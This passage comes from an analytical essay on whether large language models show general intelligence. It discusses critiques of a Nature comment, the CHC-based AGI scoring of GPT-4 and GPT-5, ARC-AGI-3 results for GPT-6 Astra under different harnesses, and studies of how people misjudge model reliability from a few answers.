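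Text does leave out some information. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, gives the example of judges, who sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons but mention only facts and legal rules in their written opinions. A model trained on those opinions has no access to the real reasons, and he says LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. A commenter asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. Ignorance seems the better description, since an intelligent person who had read only the opinions would be misled in the same way.

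### Approximation and reliability

*Nature* also published replies to the comment, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing intelligence with an increasingly good approximation of it. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that showed people from photographs that didn't, and could then do so with new photographs. In their view, this does not show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

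They cite a more recent comparison, from research that Quattrociocchi worked on, in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often gave the same final ratings. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people frequently became less confident or withheld a firm judgement, but the models tended to give a confident rating anyway. They also cite medical tests in which models answered accurately even when key information was missing, so the models must have relied on something else. Their performance became unstable when researchers changed the tests slightly.

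This is good evidence that a model and a person can reach the same answer in different ways. It does not support the further claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the processes behind it. They found the difference by looking at more behaviour, in cases where a careful judge and an overconfident one would act differently. Chen and colleagues could accept that the processes differ, since they never required a machine to think like a human. They would find the overconfidence harder to dismiss, because it is a fault in any judge.

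Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, and that success on a set of benchmarks is a much lower standard. In their view, the models of early 2026 lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and depended on people to set up and check their work. Tests could show that newer models don't have these limits.

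Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but economic impact is a poor measure of general intelligence. Firms can be slow to adopt a capable system, and a narrow tool can be worth billions.

### Whether "it predicts tokens" explains the behaviour

In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat both people and LLMs as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour, but people designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without attributing intelligence to them. To establish AGI, he would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

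No machine could meet that requirement, because whatever a machine does comes from its mechanism. People wouldn't meet it either if neuroscientists ever worked out everything that neurons do, yet nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. A system can be intelligent even when its parts are fully explained, as Rapaport's remark about neurons firing while someone writes an essay suggests.

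Saying that a model predicts tokens also fails to explain most of what people want to understand. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis, while its later model o4-mini was hardly affected by such irrelevant sentences. Both predict tokens, so that description cannot explain the difference. A better explanation would include how each network arrives at its probabilities.

Researchers have found some pieces of such an explanation. In 2022 a group at Anthropic described a mechanism called an induction head. When a word has appeared earlier in the text, this part of the network finds what followed it and makes the same continuation more probable. If a story introduces a character with the invented name Velko Damrin and later mentions "Velko", the mechanism makes "Damrin" more likely to come next, even if that name never appeared in the training data. This explains a particular ability, which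 "it predicts tokens" does not. It also shows that the network can apply a rule to new material, though this one rule does not amount to general intelligence.

Similar research could in principle show whether a model answers a question about road salt by recall or by using a representation of how freezing works. "It predicts tokens" would be true in both cases, because it describes the form of the output and part of the training rather than the process that produces the answer.

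Vannacci is right that people know something relevant about LLMs, and Maudlin makes better use of this point. When a person answers a question well, a listener usually knows that the speaker grew up, went to school and is using a human brain without help from a phone. Maudlin argues that anyone looking for the best explanation of the answer has to take this into account. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved, while a large team of engineers built the computer.

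Chen and colleagues are right to want one standard for people and machines, but the same standard of evidence can give different results when the background knowledge differs. Applying it fairly to a chatbot means allowing for the text it was trained on, as a teacher allows for a pupil having seen the exam paper.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could convince him. He answered that output alone could not, because of the look-up table. His argument does not support such a firm answer. Background knowledge can make an answer weaker evidence without making it worthless, and a success that would be very unlikely through recall or imitation should still count. The only system whose output would never count is a complete look-up table, which nobody can build.

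Salvaggio also calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it, and says that engineers designed LLMs to deceive people who judge intelligence by behaviour. That description fits poorly with training a model to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Testing is circular when developers train on a test's own questions or close copies of them. But schools also teach a subject and then examine pupils on it, and their exams are informative as long as the questions are new.

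### How the verdict depends on the definition

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, points out that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. A system could have a good deal of general intelligence without meeting a demanding definition of AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a measure that shows how far a system falls short of such a definition. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results.

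| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
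| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly, or react to an image | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 points for everything else. The first four abilities overlap heavily with the domains that Chen and colleagues list under breadth, so GPT-5 looks nearly complete by their definition. It is little more than halfway there by the definition used for the scoring, with 57 of 100 points. The two groups could reach these different conclusions even if they agreed about everything GPT-5 can do.

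The ten-part measure is too strict as a minimum for general intelligence. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compared LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and did not think such deficits ruled out general intelligence. A person who could store no new memories would lose 10 points, and someone both blind and deaf would lose most of the 20 points for seeing and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which takes more than a university degree. Their measure is better suited to showing where a model falls short of such a person.

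Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strong ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that can take in a very long text can keep all its notes on a project in its input, and so appears to remember the project. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and eventually fails when the work lasts days or weeks. Internet search can hide poor recall in a similar way. A user who sees only the results of a short task may therefore credit the model with an ability it doesn't have.

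The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, so mathematics can compensate for missing memory. They warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises such imbalances by using generalised means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here each x is the score for one ability, as a share of full marks, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. With p = 0.5 it gives about 49%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for GPT-5 because one of its scores is zero. The paper combines the results over a range of values of p and gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. This is lower than 57%, though the abilities measured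 are the same, because it reflects the view that general intelligence requires balance.

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both released before the *Nature* comment. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, who helped develop the measure, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja wrote in a later note on their essay that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

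Others have claimed, without using this measure, that AI already has general intelligence. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of both the ten-part definition and the reply to Chen and colleagues, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester describes the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and agrees with Huang, but uses its own definition from August 2025. That definition requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building tools.

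Forrester found that Astra only just met the requirement for learning, although it loses what it learns when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system still remembers the next day, so on that evidence they would give Astra no points for memory storage.

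## ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra: a test of learning in unfamiliar games

The case for calling GPT-6 Astra AGI rests partly on its results in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released the test on 25 March 2026. The best language model at the time scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's rescoring in April. On 3 September Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with software that preserved more of what it had worked out during a game.

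### What the player has to work out

The games the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) appear on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. People see a coloured picture, while language models receive the grid as text, with a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and should try to win.

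One public game is called s5i5, a deliberately meaningless name chosen to give no hint of the goal. The player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured pieces by clicking controls elsewhere in the grid. On one level, the control at coordinates (59, 11) lengthened one piece, while the control at (49, 18) rotated part of the mechanism. A new player has to click, watch what changes, and work out both what each control does and which arrangement will end the level.

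The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. The first level is easy enough to win by luck, and in a game called ls20, random moves win it about once in 355 attempts. The designers wanted random play to win later levels no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different. *Schema* (2026) reports that the public games have 183 levels in total. The foundation uses half of the private games to test companies' models and keeps the other half for a competition. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the half used to test companies' models.

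### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how far it gets. For each level it completes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level. The foundation stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%. A very efficient model can score up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game. Later levels count for more, as in this invented example of a five-level game.

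| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Stopped at 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 15.0 |

The model completed three of the five levels but scored only 15%. Low scores are therefore easy to misread. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Alberto concluded in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that it had solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score alone doesn't show that.

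The human baseline comes from tests on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisers never mentioned AI to them. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. Ten people tried each game. The foundation ranked the people who completed each level by number of actions and used the middle result as the baseline, so with five finishers the baseline is the third-best result. The Decoder reported that in March the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at that time and 0.50% in the April revision of the foundation's paper.

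The foundation also says that humans score 100%, but this is not an average. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten people finished it, and sent the rest back to the designers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, Astra's 62.7% on the harder private games was probably better than an average person's score.

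### Why the designers chose unfamiliar games

Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that standard, conversations and exams are poor tests because they also reward existing knowledge, and familiar games have the same weakness. AI Engineer reports that Greg Kamradt, who leads the foundation, objected to Pokémon as a test because models' training data already included material about it. An observer can't tell how much a model learns while playing and how much it recalls.

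The foundation had run into this problem with its earlier tests. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 one of these puzzles as plain numbers, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the designers use, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The foundation concluded that training data contained a great deal of ARC material, and that developers may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, on purpose or not. It therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It also checked that the games differed by testing whether one short program could solve two of them.

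A system that could only recall or imitate would rarely finish such a game in about as many moves as a person. Finishing in that few moves is much better evidence that a system can learn new rules than a fluent answer about road salt is. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence than of learning new rules, because a system might learn grid games quickly and other things slowly.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

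Scores hardly moved at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. Anthropic did not explain the jump, according to The Decoder, which considered targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) plausible causes. Six weeks later, Astra more than doubled that score.

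ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. In the game s5i5, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. These notes are better evidence of how Astra played than an explanation given afterwards would be, because Astra used them on later turns to keep track of the game.

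Several people had taken the earlier failures as signs of a basic limit. In a 2025 preview of the test, the best entry scored 12.58%, mostly by trying many actions to find a winning combination. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from the gap between this entry and human players that AI systems "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". The foundation wrote in its own paper that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. It also expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. By September, AI systems had overcome both limits in these games.

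Part of the limit had not been in the models at all.

### The harness and the 99.9%

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and number of attempts. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately plain and treats every company's model alike. In July, OpenAI examined the official set-up and found that the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh at each turn. The model could still see past moves and its own brief notes, but the software deleted the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

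OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. (The 38.3% is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from harder games.)

The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use such features. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

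| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so most of that gain probably came from a better record of the game. TNW also criticises a widely shared comparison, which it had itself printed, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

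Both columns used the same network, as did the tests of GPT-4.5 with and without its persona. Here, though, the change made the model more successful at solving problems. Whether that success can be credited to the model depends on what the harness contributes.

Some harnesses contribute a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one for three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without it. The harness helped only where its designers' ideas fit the game, so the 97.1% is partly due to them.

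ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter adds only memory. It preserves what Astra has worked out, and since human testers could also remember their last few minutes of play, it is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter is better for judging what a finished product can do. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers reported the settings and cost.

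ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs are less useful for comparing Astra with people.

### Whether Astra's score shows general intelligence

OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, effectively the maximum. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated when Astra uses the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness Astra still missed more than a third of the points.

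The launch announcement also quoted Kamradt saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This measure of efficiency excludes computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

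ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the result impressive and welcomed the symbolic notes, since he had argued for years that AI needed explicit models of the world. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. His view, which he called very tentative, is mainly a prediction that further tests could confirm or refute.

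In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Astra scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Astra's skill at learning games evidently did not make it equally good at controlling a robot, though moving an arm accurately also requires abilities that a turn-based puzzle doesn't. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on paid work, so it was unclear whether Astra met OpenAI's own economic definition of AGI.

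Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. The designers meant them to test reasoning, and argued that Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with the Duke harness showed that models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception affects scores more than planning does. If so, some of the rise in scores since March may come from models reading the grids better rather than learning better.

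Practice may also explain Astra's performance. The format has been public since July 2025, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation had warned that developers could generate lookalike games and train on them, which would raise scores without improving performance elsewhere. Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game as it played. But someone who has practised on hundreds of puzzle games will learn the next one faster, without necessarily learning law or carpentry any faster.

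### When revising a test moves the goal

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019 and remained difficult for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for just over five months. ARC Prize is already considering what to test next, including open-ended innovation. Critics could object that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it.

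ARC Prize's own statements partly support the charge. ARC Prize said on its website that people could declare that AGI had arrived when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous year's competition, treated action efficiency in the new games as a measure of learning efficiency. Semafor reported in April that the test would warn when AGI arrived. Astra then beat the human baseline for action efficiency, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI.

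On the other hand, the foundation's paper defined AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No collection of grid games could show that a system has this ability. The paper also called the gap between AI and people "a moving target" and said that new versions of the test would be necessary. The foundation previewed the games in July 2025, and the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored only 24%, so it did not invent them to avoid conceding defeat on the previous test. It kept the same definition of AGI, but its publicity made the test sound more decisive than that definition allowed.

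Revising a test is good science when the old one no longer distinguishes between systems, or turns out to measure something narrower than its designers intended. It helps if they say beforehand what a pass would show. Moving the goal means counting failure as evidence against general intelligence but refusing to count success as evidence for it, and the rules of probability forbid this. In an invented example, an observer gives models a 20% chance of having general intelligence and a 25% chance of passing a test. If a failure would lower the first figure to 10%, a pass has to raise it to 50%, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the original 20%:

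0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

An observer who thought from the start that the games had little to do with general intelligence could reasonably give little weight to Astra's 99.9%, provided they had also given little weight to the 0.50% in March.

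## How people judge a model from a few answers

ARC Prize tested Astra on dozens of private games before publishing a score, whereas an ordinary user decides what else to use a chatbot for after seeing its answers to a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make that decision and how it can go wrong.

### The human generalization function

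Vafa and colleagues describe a user's expectations with what they call the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). Here f is a model, x′ is a question the user has seen it answer, and x is a question the user has not asked yet. The value of b is the probability the user assigns to the model answering x correctly, given how it answered x′. Before seeing that answer, the user assigns the probability b(x | f).

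Suppose a user gives a chatbot a 60% chance of correctly explaining why road salt stops working in extreme cold. The chatbot then correctly explains why salt melts ice, and the user raises the figure to 80%. The function's value for this pair of questions is 0.8, and the change in belief is 0.2.

To find out how people generalize, the researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects such as mathematics, literature and law, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models. People recruited through Prolific estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples.

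For most randomly chosen pairs, the first answer did not change people's minds. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to do so, and used more of those as the survey went on.

People's revisions were fairly predictable. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the researchers trained on the survey responses. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

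BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change people's beliefs about a model. For example, people's expectations of how a model will do on a complex chemistry question stay about the same if it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but are likely to change if it gets the colour question wrong. One participant explained a change of belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

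### How a better model can give worse results

All models answer the same questions on a benchmark, so a model that is better at every kind of question gets a higher score. Users choose their own questions, and they ask different models different questions.

Suppose model A answers 30% of hard questions and 90% of easy ones correctly, while model B answers 60% and 92%. Users try each model on one hard question. A fails and B succeeds, so from then on they give A only easy questions and B an equal mix of easy and hard ones.

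| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard questions | 30% | 60% |
| Correct on easy questions | 90% | 92% |
| What users see first | Failure on a hard question | Success on a hard question |
| What they then ask | Easy questions only | Half hard, half easy |
| Correct answers in use | 90% | (60% + 92%) / 2 = 76% |

B is better at both kinds of question, but more of the answers its users get are wrong. Whether this makes them worse off depends on what a mistake costs. If a user has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, A answers only the easy ones and gets 45 right and 5 wrong. B answers all 100 and gets 76 right and 24 wrong. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost c:

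Value of A = 45 − 5c

Value of B = 76 − 24c

The two are equal when c is 31/19, or about 1.6. Someone looking for cat names loses nothing by reading a bad suggestion, so they should prefer B. Someone checking drug doses could lose far more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one, so they would be better off with A. They would do even better by giving B only the easy questions, since 46 − 4c is always more than 45 − 5c. But one success on a hard question has persuaded them that B can handle other hard questions too.

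Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. They used BERT to simulate what users would believe after seeing one answer, and compared these beliefs with the models' actual answers to other questions. Each comparison received the score

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and b is the simulated belief that it would. A higher α gives more weight to the model's mistakes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

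| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when a mistake counted no more than a success, and worst when a mistake counted 99 times as much. The researchers concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them.

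Their reasoning shows that this can happen, but the scores are weak evidence that it did with GPT-4. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that the simulated users gave those wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, only slightly more than the 61% for Alpaca. Both figures are far below the 99% at which such a cautious user would rely on the model. The participants also only made predictions and never chose which questions to give a model.

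### Why the same rule works for people

The habit of generalizing from a few answers comes from judging people, where it usually works well. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains this with a simple model of ability, similar to those used in standardized school tests. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each question has a single level of difficulty. More able pupils do better on every question, and everyone does worse on harder ones.

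Under these assumptions, some results are much more informative than others. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Result | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 5% | 10 in favour of strong |
| Solves an easy problem | 95% | 70% | 1.4 in favour of strong |
| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 95% | 1.9 in favour of weak |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% | 30% | 6 in favour of weak |

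A teacher is therefore right to pay most attention to a pupil's successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones. The teacher can also assume that a pupil who solves hard problems will solve most of the easy ones, because people usually learn the easy material first. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Hardly any student is like that, but a model with uneven abilities could be, and a user who had seen it do multivariable calculus would expect it to do single-variable calculus too.

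In a small extra experiment, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without telling them which came from people and which from LLMs. Participants were better at predicting whether a person would get another question right than whether an LLM would. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the result is suggestive at most.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the assumption about difficulty. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each one was by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost every adult solved.

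The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

| Chance of a correct answer | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual result | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people, which was true on average. They also expected it to struggle with the problems that people struggle with, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and write it as

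perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the AI's difficulties entirely by human ones.

### Impressive answers and silly mistakes

In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and revised their estimate. They raised it more after ChatGPT solved a problem that people find hard than after it solved an easy one, a difference the researchers estimated at about 13 percentage points. After a failure, they lowered it about 5 points more if the problem was easy than if it was hard. Neither difference was justified, because how hard people found these problems did not predict ChatGPT's performance on them. Raux told Zaino in *New research highlights the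 psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that projection leads people to "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

Overreacting to an AI's success on hard problems can lead people to use it for too much. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants mathematics problems, each marked blue or green, and asked them to assign each one to a person or an AI. The green problems were hard for people, who solved 23% of them, compared with 78% of the blue ones. The AI solved 66% of each colour. The best policy was to give the green problems to the AI and the blue ones to people.

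Participants made 60 choices, learning after each one whether their pick had answered correctly. They then made a final decision for another set of each colour. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both colours. When the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box", 15% did so, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% of those who saw the named AI. The groups were small, and the researchers had set success rates that made overuse likely. Still, the result suggests that a humanlike presentation encourages people to apply what they know about humans, even when they have plenty of feedback.

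A silly mistake can have the opposite effect. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had given useless answers. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Explaining where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, while naming the best brand of baby food would be a bizarre one.

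Parents' belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the strange mistakes. Given a choice between links to the chatbot and to parenting articles, 39% of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, and most of its answers received high ratings for usefulness. A human adviser who confused car seats with baby food would probably be bad at the rest of the job, but Dewey was not. Parents would still have been right to avoid a chatbot that often made such mistakes.

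People reacted to the mistakes of earlier programs in the same way. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which people became reluctant to use a forecasting program after watching it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

### Errors that users do not expect

Users could protect themselves from a model's errors if it were always right on easy questions or if its mistakes were easy to spot. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) checked whether either condition held for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and BLOOM, an open model from a large scientific collaboration.

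The researchers asked the models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and do practical jobs such as rearranging an agenda. They asked each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also asked people to predict how hard the questions would be.

The models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, so difficulty for humans predicted the models' performance better here than in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a sum with 100-digit numbers is far harder than anything in a school test. But the models also got easy questions wrong, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions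 up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues describe how a few correct answers mislead users. Early models failed at simple sums, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers with 50 or more digits, which encouraged people to rely on them. Yet these models might answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly and fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

Zhou and colleagues found that newer models gave more correct answers overall but improved less on easy questions than on hard ones. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, slightly overstated this finding when he told Science Media Centre Spain that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. Zhou and colleagues use "less reliable" to mean that users have more trouble predicting when a model will be wrong.

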